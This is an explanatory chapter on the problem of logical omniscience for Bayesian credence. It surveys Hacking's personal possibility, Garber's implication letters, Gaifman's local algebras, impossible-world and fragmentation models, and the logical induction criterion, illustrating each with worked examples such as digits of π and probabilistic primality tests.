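A standard of coherence that a bounded reasoner could apply would have to depend on the logical relations it has already found. Hacking proposed such a standard in 1967. The ordinary axioms refer to logic in two places, where they require credence 1 in logical truths and where they add the credences of sentences that cannot both be true. Hacking replaced logic in both places with the person's knowledge:

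1. c(A) is always a number from 0 to 1.
2. If the person knows that A is true, c(A) = 1.
3. If the person knows that A and B are not both true, c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B).

Hacking expressed this in terms of possibility. A sentence is *personally possible* for someone who does not know that it is false, even if it is logically impossible.

Savage's bettor satisfies these axioms with a credence of 1/10 in each possible digit, and so does the student who has a credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law before filling in its truth table. After completing the fourth row, the student knows the formula is true, and axiom 2 requires a credence of 1 in it.

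### How much does a person know?

How demanding these axioms are depends on what counts as knowledge. In the strictest sense, which Hacking called the divine sense, people know everything that follows from what they know, so the axioms are as demanding as the ordinary ones.

A weaker reading requires only that someone who knows A and knows "if A then B" also knows B. This is the rule of modus ponens. It covers one step at a time, but it applies again to each conclusion. Some complete proof systems for first-order logic have modus ponens as their only rule, so under this reading a person who knew the axioms of such a system would know every valid sentence.

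Hacking therefore chose the weakest reading, under which knowing some things never guarantees knowing another. A person can know A, know "if A then B", and know that modus ponens is a correct rule, yet not know B because they have never put these together.

This reading also gives calculation a value. In an example of Hacking's, multiplying two numbers in binary would settle a bet. Betting on a guess is worth 80 cents to the bettor, and betting after the calculation is worth $2.40, so the calculation adds $1.60. If each step costs 25 cents in effort, a six-step calculation costs $1.50 and is worth doing, but a seven-step calculation costs $1.75, so the bettor does better to guess. The ordinary axioms can't represent this choice, because they require the bettor to be certain of the product from the start.

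The comparison works because anyone can estimate beforehand how many steps a multiplication will take, which nobody can do for the proof of an open conjecture.

### The objection from modus ponens

The weakest reading permits too much. Suppose someone has credence 1 in A, 1 in "if A then B" and 0.5 in B. Ordinary coherence requires credence 1 in B. On Hacking's axioms, the three credences conflict only if the person has noticed that A and "if A then B" rule out not-B, and the axioms don't require anyone to notice this. Kelly can be sure that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near one is in danger, and still doubt that she is in danger without violating an axiom, as long as she hasn't noticed the implication.

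Hacking replied that a bettor who knows no more than such a person could still catch some mistakes. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring answer with the philosopher Ellery Eells's remark that if the bettor must be as unaware as the person, then people count as rational whenever they are not aware of an incoherence, however obvious.

Pettigrew keeps Hacking's axioms and looks elsewhere for the missing criticism. On this account, learning of any kind removes personal possibilities. Hearing that South Africa won the 2019 Rugby World Cup removes the possibility that England did, provided the person has already ruled out there being two winners. Finishing a proof removes the possibilities where its conclusion is false. Since logical and empirical learning both remove possibilities, a theorem about the value of evidence can apply to both.

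The theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, concerns someone who can get information before making a choice without giving anything up for it. By that person's own credences, waiting for the information never lowers the expected value of the choice, because they can still do whatever they would have done without it. Waiting raises the expected value if some possible result would change the choice for the better. Pettigrew uses the theorem to explain when logical ignorance deserves criticism. A reasoner with unlimited computing and memory loses nothing by calculating, so it is still required to be omniscient. For everyone else, the resources that calculating takes matter. Kelly can put two beliefs together with almost no effort, and her safety may depend on it, whereas a student with a 300-letter formula has a good excuse.

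But the theorem uses the person's own credences, which may themselves be the problem. If Kelly is unsure whether she is in danger, she expects to gain by thinking about it, but if she is certain that she is safe, she expects thinking to change nothing and so to be worthless. The criticism therefore applies more easily to people who doubt an obvious conclusion than to people who are sure that it is false.

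### Garber's extra sentences

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, accepts the ordinary axioms and changes the language instead. Garber's starting point is a problem that Clark Glymour raised in 1980 about evidence that scientists already have. In 1915 Einstein supported the general theory of relativity by showing that it explained a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the peculiarity for more than half a century, so Einstein's credence in this evidence, e, was already 1. For any theory h,

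c(h given e) = c(h and e) / c(e) = c(h),

and the evidence seems unable to support the theory at all.

Garber argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical fact, that the theory entails the known orbit. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this on first hearing of the theory, and so could never have discovered it. Assuming omniscience therefore makes it harder to describe how people learn about planets, as well as how they learn mathematics.

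Good had suggested letting people be incoherent for a while and repairing their credences whenever they find an entailment. Garber objects that this doesn't determine how the credences should change. Someone who learns that h entails e must make c(h and e) equal to c(h), but can do so by lowering c(h), raising c(h and e), or raising both to a common value. The discovery could therefore raise c(h), lower it or leave it unchanged. In Einstein's case the rule requires no change, because if c(e) is 1, c(h and e) already equals c(h).

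Garber's own method uses a small language made for one problem. It has letters for the theories and the evidence, and it also gives each implication in question, such as "h implies e", its own letter. Every other sentence is built from these letters with "not", "and" and "or". A truth table for this language has rows where "h implies e" is true and rows where it is false, whether or not h actually implies e, so coherence allows any credence in "h implies e".

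To give the new letter some of the meaning of "implies", Garber requires

c(A and B and "A implies B") = c(A and "A implies B").

Truth-table rows where A and "A implies B" are true but B is false get zero probability. Anyone certain of both A and "A implies B" must then be certain of B, which Hacking's axioms did not guarantee.

In Garber's numerical example, e is true in every row that has positive weight:

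| h | "h implies e" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 |
| true | false | 0.1 |
| false | true | 0.1 |
| false | false | 0.5 |

The credence in the theory and the credence that it implies the evidence both start at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the physicist proves the implication, only the first and third rows remain, and the credence in the theory rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The rise depends on the choice of weights. With 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 in the same order, both credences would again start at 0.4, but the same proof would lower the credence in the theory to 0.25. The proof raises the credence in the theory if and only if the person considers the implication more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Garber could not find an informative general description of when this is reasonable. The method shows that coherence permits Einstein's change of mind, but it does not explain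 why the change was a good one.

Garber's condition also captures little of what implication means. As Garber notes, a person would satisfy it by reading "A implies B" as "A and B". The condition does not require someone who is certain that A implies B, and that B implies C, to be certain that A implies C. One can add rules for this and other properties of implication, but each added rule leaves the reasoner less freedom to doubt logical facts and brings it closer to omniscience.

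### What the new letters leave untouched

Since the small language obeys the ordinary axioms, the person must still be certain of all its tautologies. Garber considers this "a far cry from logical omniscience", because most entailments of interest to scientists depend on quantifiers and mathematics, which the letters do not show. Eells objects that some of the language's tautologies are extremely complex, and that it would be wrong to demand certainty about them.

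This objection becomes more serious as the number of letters grows. Einstein's case needs three, so even a very long sentence about it takes only eight rows of a truth table to check. But the method adds a letter for each possible implication from a theory to a piece of evidence. Ten theories and ten pieces of evidence have 100 such implications, which makes 120 letters and about 10³⁶ rows. Checking coherence by truth table is infeasible for a language that large, although the method was meant to help people who can't see all the consequences of their theories.

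The method also doesn't represent the effort that reasoning takes. It treats "h implies e" as a single sentence letter whether the proof takes one line or ten years, and it doesn't model how the reasoner discovers the implication. Skipper and Bjerring conclude that Garber has misidentified the limitation. In their view, people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning in their language, not because the language is small.

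Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no method of this kind solves the problem of old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian theory can deal with it directly. If he is right, Garber's method loses its original purpose. But people would still be unsure whether some theories imply some results, and would need credences to bet on the answer.

### Opinions about fewer sentences

A reasoner can also reduce the burden by having fewer opinions. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, observe that de Finetti's coherence does not require credences in every logical combination of the sentences a person has opinions about. A theory can therefore allow such gaps without abandoning the classical standard.

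But allowing gaps in a reasoner's credences does not permit a credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law. To permit it, a theory has to restrict which logical facts count against that credence, as well as which sentences the theory covers.

### Gaifman's local algebras

Under Gaifman's 2004 proposal, a proof counts only if every line, including the axioms it uses, belongs to a finite set S of sentences, which represents those the reasoner is taking into account. One sentence locally implies another if such a proof leads from the first to the second, and two sentences are locally incompatible if such a proof shows that they are not both true. The probability axioms then apply with these local relations in place of the logical ones. Gaifman calls the resulting structure a local algebra.

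Whether credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" are acceptable depends on S. If S contains little besides these three sentences, the reasoner only has to give the conjunction no more credence than either part, so 0.2 is acceptable. Suppose S also contains "A and not-B", "B or (A and not-B)" and the lines of the short proofs that connect them to the rest. Since A is true either with B or without it, "A and not-B" must get 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is incompatible with B, so "B or (A and not-B)" must get 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is impossible. Enlarging S exposes the mistake, much as thinking about a further question can expose a mistake in someone's earlier answers.

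Counting every proof up to a certain length, say 100 lines, would excuse a reasoner from few of the constraints that longer proofs impose, although it might seem simpler. Suppose the shortest proof from A to B has 60 lines, the shortest from B to C also has 60, and the shortest from A to C has 120. Then A implies B and B implies C within the limit, but A does not imply C, so implication is no longer transitive. The first two implications still require c(A) ≤ c(B) and c(B) ≤ c(C). Together these give c(A) ≤ c(C), so the reasoner has to respect the 120-line proof anyway. Longer proofs break up in the same way into short stages, each leading from what the reasoner has established so far to that and one more line.

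Local implication does not have this defect. If S contains every line of the proof from A to B and every line of the proof from B to C, it also contains every line of the combined proof. S still limits the length of proofs, because a proof that never repeats a line can't have more lines than S has sentences. The first-order derivations of Boolos's inference about the function f are too long for anyone to write down, so the inference will never be a local implication for a human reasoner who uses that proof system.

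Local implication is also easy to test. In a proof system with modus ponens as its only rule, a program can start with A and the axioms in S, add each sentence of S that follows from two it already has, and repeat until it finds nothing new. If S has 1,000 sentences, the program needs at most 1,000 rounds and checks at most a million pairs in each. It always finishes, even if the sentences are about arithmetic, where ordinary implication is undecidable. The local axioms then become linear equations and inequalities with one unknown for each sentence in S, rather than one for each row of a truth table.

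### A number that is probably prime

Gaifman applies this to a common practice in computing. Programs that need large primes usually test a candidate n by picking a smaller number at random and doing a short calculation with it. A prime n always passes, while an odd composite n passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices, as Michael Rabin proved in 1980. Such a composite number therefore passes ten independent tests with probability at most (1/4)¹⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

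This figure is the probability, over the random choices, that n passes the tests if it is composite. A person who wants to use n needs the probability that n is composite if it passes, which also depends on their credence that n is prime before any testing. Suppose that credence is 1 in 1,000, so the odds that n is composite are 999 to 1. Ten passed tests multiply these odds by at most 2⁻²⁰, which leaves them at no more than 999/1,048,576, or about 0.00095 to 1. The probability that n is composite is then below 2⁻¹⁰, which is about 0.00098, so the probability that n is prime is above 1 − 2⁻¹⁰.

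The conclusion depends on the starting credence. If it were 1 in 10 million, the same ten passes would guarantee a probability of only about 9 per cent.

Under the ordinary axioms, someone who is certain of elementary arithmetic can't have either starting credence. As with 2⁶⁷ − 1, arithmetic already settles whether n is prime, so the tests can't change the credence. It doesn't help to treat the 1 in 1,000 as the chance of picking a prime from a range where one number in 1,000 is prime, because the person already knows which number was picked and wants to know whether that number is prime. In a local algebra, the credence is legitimate as long as S does not contain a complete proof that n is prime or that it is composite. S can still contain Rabin's theorem and the results of the ten tests, so the reasoner can learn from them by the usual rule.

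### Where the first credence comes from

The local axioms do not favour 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10 million. They also do not favour a bettor who gives each possible value of a digit of π a credence of 1/10 over one who is almost certain that the digit is 7 because they consider 7 lucky. Both bettors' credences are consistent with all the proofs they have.

The prime number theorem can guide credences about whether a number is prime. It implies that about one in every ln n of the numbers close to n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about one in 1,000 for numbers of about 434 digits. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, mentions this use of the theorem and proposes a general way to judge such credences. MacFie evaluates a whole method of assigning credences to a family of questions, because asking which credence is best for a single mathematical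 question isn't useful when the best is always 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. For a given limit on computation and a given frequency of each question, the preferred method is the one with the best average accuracy. If a method must give every 434-digit number the same credence, about 1 in 1,000 does best under the Brier score, but a method with time for ten random tests can do far better.

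The choice of family affects the starting probability. Every prime of that size ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so about 1 in 400 of the numbers with those endings are prime. Someone who has seen that n ends in one of these digits should start from 1 in 400. MacFie also assumes that whoever compares the methods can work out how accurate each one is and how many resources it uses, although this may be harder than answering the original questions. Without this assumption, the comparison would need its own theory of reasoning with limited resources, which would need another, and so on without end.

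### What a local algebra still idealizes

A reasoner with a local algebra is logically omniscient inside it. The reasoner must respect every proof whose lines all lie in S. If S has 1,000 sentences, that includes a proof that uses 900 of them in an order nobody has tried. A computer can find all such proofs, but a person would miss many. This requirement now rules out Kelly's mistake, provided S contains her two beliefs and the conclusion, but it also rules out some mistakes that anyone might make. The credences also remain exact numbers, as in the classical theory.

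The model doesn't determine which sentences belong to S. Adding a single lemma can complete several proofs at once, and credences that satisfied the axioms before may then violate them. In the example with A and B, the reasoner who discovers the sum of 1.1 can lower the credence in A, lower the credence in B or raise the credence in "A and B". Garber's complaint about Good's repairs applies here too, since the local axioms rule out the old credences without determining which new ones should replace them. Hacking's bettor weighs the benefit of the steps of a multiplication against the effort they take, but the model includes no such comparison for adding a sentence to S.

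## Impossible worlds and fragmented belief

A local algebra allows logical doubt by limiting which proofs count. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding possibilities instead. Hintikka was writing about belief, and Skipper and Bjerring translate the idea into credences. The credence in a sentence is still the total weight of the worlds where it is true, but some of these worlds may now be *impossible*, meaning they break the laws of logic or mathematics. A world can be treated as a list of the sentences true there. Savage's bettor can then give equal weight to ten worlds that all contain the axioms of arithmetic but each have a different value for the remote digit of π. Each value gets credence 1/10, even though nine of the worlds are impossible.

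### Which impossible worlds to admit

If every list of sentences counts as a world, the probability axioms no longer rule anything out. Credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" are incoherent, but these weights reproduce them:

| Which of the three are true in the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, "A and B" | 0.2 |
| A, B | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 |
| none | 0.3 |

The world with weight 0.4 makes both conjuncts true but not their conjunction. The same method can reproduce any credences from 0 to 1 in any finite list of sentences.

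Dogramaci similarly charges J. Robert G. Williams with vacuity for rewriting the axioms in terms of what might be true from a person's own point of view. Williams wanted to allow doubt about principles such as "A or not-A", which some philosophers give up in response to logical paradoxes. The rewritten axioms require credence 1 only in what, for that person, must be true. A student who is certain of thinking but unsure of existing does not violate them, because for this student non-existence might be true. Someone with credence 1/2 in rain, 1/2 in snow and 3/4 in "rain or snow" does not violate them either. If this person seemed to regard rain and snow as exclusive, their credences would be a reason to say that they think both might happen.

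Williams replied that a person may accept a particular logic, which then limits their worlds whatever they say. This gives the axioms some force but brings back the original problem, because anyone who accepts classical logic and is certain of PA's axioms would have to be certain of everything that follows from them. Skipper and Bjerring point out that a weaker logic would not help much, since people are not omniscient about weaker logics either.

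A natural compromise, admitting only worlds that respect every easy inference, brings back logical omniscience. If A entails B, a chain of easy steps leads from A to B. A world that contains A but lacks B must therefore contain the premises of some step in the chain but lack its conclusion, so the compromise excludes it.

Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that a more modest requirement fails too. Call a world blatantly impossible if it contains some sentence and its negation, or if one application of a simple rule produces such a pair. *If every world has to settle every sentence, by containing either it or its negation, then every impossible world is blatantly impossible.*

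To see why, take a world that settles every sentence and is not blatantly impossible. It contains exactly one of A and not-A. If it contains A and "if A then B", it also contains B, since otherwise it would contain not-B and modus ponens would produce a contradiction. If it contains the negation of "if A then B", it contains A and not-B for a similar reason. These are the truth-table rules for "not" and "if … then", and we can define the other connectives from those two. The world therefore matches a row of a truth table, so it is possible.

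This result does not apply to worlds that leave some sentences unsettled. Consider a world that contains only p, "if p then q", "if q then r" and not-r. No single step produces a contradiction, because the world contains neither q nor not-q. Adding q would yield r by modus ponens, which contradicts not-r, and adding not-q would contradict q, which follows from p and "if p then q". But Bjerring doubts that incomplete worlds solve the whole problem. A world that contains "A and B" but leaves A unsettled hardly suits a reasoner who can see that a conjunction implies its parts.

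### Limiting the steps of reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring admit every incomplete or inconsistent list as an impossible world, so their model allows a reasoner's present credences to be as incoherent as we like. Their constraints concern the credences that the reasoner can reach by thinking. They use three definitions, with R as a fixed set of inference rules:

- A set of sentences *n-entails* a sentence if at most n applications of rules in R lead from the set to the sentence.
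- An *n-expansion* of an impossible world is an impossible world that keeps all its sentences and adds only sentences that it n-entails. A possible world is its own only n-expansion, because it already contains everything that follows from it.
- An *n-step reasoning process* replaces each world that has positive weight with one of its n-expansions, which inherits the weight.

Three theorems follow:

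1. If A n-entails B and c(A) = x, some n-step process leads to a credence of at least x in B.
2. If the rules prove A from no premises within n steps, some n-step process leads to c(A) = 1.
3. If A n-entails B, some n-step process leads to credence 1 in B given A.

Skipper and Bjerring calculate the conditional credence in B given A by dividing the weight of the worlds that contain both sentences by the weight of the worlds that contain A. The usual ratio, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in A, does not work here because a world can contain A and B without containing "A and B".

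Suppose that Kelly, the hiker near the grizzly cub, is certain of three premises: she is near a cub; if she is near a cub, its mother is close; if its mother is close, Kelly is in danger. Let R contain only modus ponens, and let her worlds be as follows:

| Sentences in the world | Weight | Can add in one step | Can add in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| the premises | 0.5 | "its mother is close" | both conclusions |
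| the premises and "its mother is close" | 0.3 | "Kelly is in danger" | "Kelly is in danger" |
| the premises and both conclusions | 0.2 | nothing new | nothing new |

Kelly's credence that she is in danger starts at 0.2. One step of inference can raise it to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and two steps can raise it to 1. Respecting easy inferences does not make her omniscient, because two one-step inferences in a row count as a two-step inference.

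Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what reasoners can infer but not what they should infer. Doing nothing counts as an n-step process, so Kelly could leave her credence at 0.2 without breaking any rule. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory should not require particular inferences, just as it should not require people to gather all the evidence within reach. This reply is reasonable for trivial conclusions, but it does not explain why Kelly would be wrong to leave her credence at 0.2.

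Dogramaci's own norms for reasoning could fill the gap. One applies when a person is considering A and B, has less credence in B than in A, and is in a position to know that A is true only if B is. The person must then use that knowledge to raise their credence in B or lower their credence in A. Dogramaci assumes that simple deductions put people in a position to know the conclusions, while remote theorems require a proof.

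### One person with several credence functions

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) uses only possible worlds and coherent functions, but it gives each person several functions. In its example, two people are trying to complete a crossword entry with four blanks followed by M and T. One writes DREA, and the other is stuck. Both can spell "dreamt" in an essay, and both would answer correctly if asked whether it is an English word ending in "mt". The person who is stuck has the information but cannot use it for this task.

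Elga and Rayo represent a person by an *access table*, which pairs each kind of situation with a credence function. For the person who is stuck, it might include these rows:

| Situation | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | high |
| working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | low |

A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to the function for the current situation. The low credence does not mean the person doubts the spelling, because in this theory beliefs depend on the whole table.

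Logical ignorance becomes uncertainty about which sentences are true, given that words could have had other meanings. In some possible worlds people use "and" differently, so that "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is false. Elga and Rayo require logically competent people to rule out such worlds only for the sentences they are attending to. If someone is attending to A and B, then in that row

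c(not-A) = 1 − c(A), c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B),

and "A and B" gets no more credence than either part.

In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty arranges for someone to offer Watson a bet. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

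The sentence is a contradiction, since its first half requires S and its second half requires W without S. At first Watson attends only to the sentence as a whole. Elga and Rayo describe a simple model in which every sentence, however complex, starts out like an independent toss of a fair coin. So Watson's credence is 1/2, and the bet seems worth £50.

Watson decides to think before answering. When he attends to S and not-W, he learns that "S and not-W" is true exactly when S and not-W are both true, and he conditionalizes every row of his table on this. He continues through the other parts until every row gives the whole sentence credence 0, then declines the bet. Attending to another part is an option with an expected utility, so the theory determines when further thought is worthwhile.

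But the model underestimates the effort of reasoning, because it counts the effort of attending to the parts of a sentence but not the effort of combining what they imply. Watson needs at most one thought for each connective, so at most 1,000 for a sentence with 300 letters and 1,000 connectives. In the remaining worlds, all the connectives in the sentence have their usual meanings, so he is now certain of the sentence if it is a tautology. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can identify every tautology.

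### Knowing the rules without knowing the consequences

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, find a related problem with general rules. Suppose that in one row a person is certain of some premises and of modus ponens as a rule for all sentences. Then the premises are true and the rule holds in every world with positive weight. Every sentence derivable from the premises by repeated use of the rule is therefore true in all those worlds, so the person is certain of it in that row, however long the derivation.

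A defender could deny that any single row includes both the premises and the rule. Bjerring and Tang answer that people this fragmented could miss even the most obvious conclusions. A defender could also reply that people know only particular applications of a rule. But first-year logic students learn modus ponens in its general form, and learning it should not make them logically omniscient.

Elga and Rayo could also say that the person is not attending to the distant conclusions. Bjerring and Tang ask why someone with S₁, S₂ and the rule for "and" in mind would attend to "S₁ and S₂" but not to "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)". Limits on attention also no longer help once a row includes the general rule, because the rule covers even sentences the person is not attending to. A better reply may be that knowing a rule is an ability to follow it, not a piece of information. Bjerring and Tang respond that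 people who have the ability can also have the information.

Schwarz doubts both approaches because of a different example. A poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend explains that the opponent can move a bishop, leaving the player only two replies, each of which allows checkmate. The player already knew how all the pieces move, so none of this is new information, but the player had failed to put it together.

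Schwarz asks what the impossible world was like if the player gave credence to one where the move was safe. Perhaps the bishop could not move in that world, or its move was not a threat, but no answer seems plausible. Skipper and Bjerring could answer that the world is only a list containing the rules, the position and "this move is safe", but such a list records the player's mistake and does not explain it.

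Schwarz considers fragmentation more promising but still too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. A limit on steps describes this pattern better than an access table does. Elga and Rayo's simple model assumes perfect memory, so Watson never loses track. People may also fail because information is stored in a form that does not suit the task. In the crossword example, the person can go from the word to its letters but not from two letters to the word. An access table lists the situations in which this happens, but a theory of memory would have to explain why.

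### Quantifiers and arithmetic

Skipper and Bjerring's formal language has no quantifiers, and Elga and Rayo's precise condition covers only "not", "and" and "or". Neither model treats arithmetic as a special case, but some differences appear when we extend them to first-order logic and arithmetic.

Bjerring expects the result about blatantly impossible worlds to hold for stronger logics. It does hold for first-order logic if we use a complete proof system with modus ponens as its only rule and count denying an axiom as blatant. A world that settles every sentence without a blatant contradiction then contains all the axioms and everything that follows from its own sentences. By the completeness theorem, its sentences are all true in some structure. If we also count denying an axiom of PA as blatant, the remaining worlds are the complete consistent extensions of PA. Mercier and colleagues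 showed that no program can compute a mixture of those.

The collapse into omniscience extends only to what can be proved. Some of the remaining worlds wrongly contain the negation of Gödel's sentence G, and no number of easy steps from PA's axioms would reveal the error.

In Skipper and Bjerring's model, we can calculate how many steps are enough to prove every tautology up to a given length, but no program can do this for valid first-order sentences, because first-order validity is undecidable.

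Watson can tell when he has considered every part of a propositional sentence. But a sentence that begins with "for all numbers" has infinitely many instances, so there may always be another to consider.

Elga and Rayo use possible worlds, and a false arithmetical proposition is true in none of them, so every row of an access table gives it credence 0. In this sense everyone meets the truth standard, even for claims that PA leaves open, and a credence of 1/10 in a digit of π can only be a credence that a certain *sentence* is true. This seems wrong for Gottlob Frege, who built a system of logic on the assumption that every concept has an extension, the collection of things that fall under it. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system was inconsistent, and the mistake was about extensions rather than words. Elga and Rayo agree, but reply that having such a belief consists in being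 disposed to assert certain sentences and reason from them, and that an access table can represent these dispositions even if every row gives the proposition credence 0.

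## Credences that become coherent over time

Some credence functions that meet the proof standard are limit computable, meaning that a program can compute a sequence of functions c₁, c₂, c₃, …, one for each day it runs, whose values converge to those of the credence function. Every function in the sequence is nevertheless incoherent relative to PA. This approach describes how a reasoner's credences should improve over time, whereas local algebras and impossible worlds describe how they should fit together at one time.

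### Demski's prior

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a credence function that a program can approach in this way. It comes from building a theory at random:

1. Give every sentence a positive chance of selection, with chances that sum to 1.
2. Draw a sentence. Keep it if it is consistent with PA and the sentences already kept, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The credence in A is the probability that this process ever keeps A. With probability 1, a run eventually keeps either A or its negation for every sentence A, so it produces a complete consistent extension of PA, as Lindenbaum's construction does with a fixed order of sentences. The credences are a mixture of these extensions and are therefore coherent.

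To approximate these credences on day n, a program rejects a sentence only if it has found a contradiction within n steps of searching. Suppose each draw is A, not-A, B or not-B with equal probability, and PA proves that A entails B. Until the program finds the proof, it treats A and B as unrelated, so each gets credence 1/2 and "A and not-B", which PA refutes, gets 1/4. After finding the proof, the program keeps A if it draws A first (probability 1/4), or if it draws B first and then A before not-A (probability 1/8). The credence in A is therefore 3/8. A similar calculation gives 5/8 for B, and "A and not-B" gets 0.

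Convergence alone does not constrain the credences on any given day. Replacing the first trillion functions in the sequence with arbitrary ones would not change the limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives every sentence credence 0 until it finds a proof, and 1 from then on. Its credence in every theorem converges to 1, but it is no more useful to a bettor than a list of proofs. A reasoner with a coherent limit could even be certain, until a long computation finishes, both that the result will be 0 and that it will be 1.

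### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a requirement about the days before the proofs arrive. They treat credences as prices in a market with the following parts:

- **Shares.** A share in A pays out like a ticket on A in a Dutch book. On day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in A at the price cₙ(A).
- **A slow theorem prover.** By day n it has proved a finite list of sentences, for example every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
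- **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. On day n it can run for at most some fixed power of n steps. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and small changes in the prices must make only small changes in the trades.

A trader's holdings are valued using a truth table that treats each quantified sentence as a single letter. A row *survives* on day n if it makes every sentence proved by then true. The trader's net worth in a surviving row is its cash plus the value of its shares in that row.

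A trader *exploits* the prices if its net worth, over all days and surviving rows, is bounded below but not above. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 and the prover reaches the sentence on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has lost at most 49.5 by day 99. From day 100 the sentence is true in every surviving row, so the trader's profit on day n is 0.5n, which grows without bound. A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares in A at 0.2 and ten in B at 0.3. The shares cost 5 in total and are worth at least 10 once the prover reaches "A or B".

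Under de Finetti's Dutch book argument, a person's credences are incoherent if a bettor who knows enough logic can guarantee that the person loses even once. The logical induction criterion permits any finite loss and rules out only losses that grow without limit when betting against a trader that computes its trades in polynomial time.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Each day, their algorithm works roughly as follows:

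1. Take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. To make the list, pair every program with every polynomial time limit, and count a program that overruns its limit as making no trade.
2. Copy each trader once for each budget 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scale down each copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any surviving row.
3. Combine the copies into one fund, in which trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights the possible losses add up to at most 2.
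4. Find prices at which the fund's trades that day gain at most 2⁻ⁿ in any row.

If some trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would too. The fund would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit, and the other copies could cost it at most 2, so the fund would also exploit the prices. But the fund gains at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second and so on, for a total of at most 1, so neither it nor any trader exploits the prices.

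In the last step, the algorithm chooses prices by looking at the fund's trades, which themselves depend on the prices. A fixed-point argument shows that suitable prices exist despite this circularity. Given any list of prices for the sentences the fund trades, we can raise each price by the number of shares the fund would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number the fund would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous because the trading strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the fund buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, and neither kind of trade can make money. The algorithm then searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to one of these unchanged lists.

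For example, suppose the fund contains only two traders in A. The first has weight 1/2 and buys 0.8 − p shares at price p. The second has weight 1/4 and buys 0.2 − p shares, so it sells when p is above 0.2. At a price of 0.6, the first buys 0.1 of a share after weighting and the second sells 0.1, so the fund makes no net trade.

If traders did not have to be continuous, there might be no price at which they stop trading. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. A trader that bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so it makes no trade at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, with one such sentence for each day n, the sentence's price on day n converges to 0.5 as n grows.

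### A coherent limit and early learning

Every logical inductor has the properties below, provided that PA is consistent and the prover eventually lists all of PA's theorems. The same holds if PA is replaced with any other consistent theory that can represent computations.

The credence in each sentence converges, and the limits are coherent relative to PA. If the credence in A kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle and never holding more than one share. Similar trades rule out an incoherent limit. If A and B are provably incompatible but the limit for "A or B" is less than the sum of the limits for A and B, a trader can profit by repeatedly buying "A or B" and selling A and B.

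*If a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, then cₙ(Aₙ) converges to 1.* The program only needs time to write the sentences, and their proofs can be of any length. For instance, suppose a very slow computation always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA cannot prove this in general. For each input n, PA has a proof that traces the computation to the end, but running the computation may take far more than n days. For large n, a logical inductor is still almost certain by day n that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2. If its credence kept dropping below 0.99, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of at least 0.01.

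The same holds for logical relations. Even if the inductor cannot predict whether the output for n is 0, 1 or 2, its credences in the three possibilities on day n add up to nearly 1 when n is large. If PA proves that Aₙ entails Bₙ for every n, then any amount by which the credence in Aₙ exceeds the credence in Bₙ on day n shrinks to 0 as n grows.

### Digits of π

Let Aₙ be the claim that the nth digit in a chosen sequence of digits of π is 7, where the digits' positions grow so fast that nobody can compute the nth one by day n. Consider rules that give each claim a weight from 0 to 1, where the weights sum to infinity. Each rule must run in polynomial time and may also depend continuously on the prices so far. The claims look random with frequency 1/10 if the weighted proportion of true claims converges to 1/10 under every such rule. If they do, cₙ(Aₙ) also converges to 1/10.

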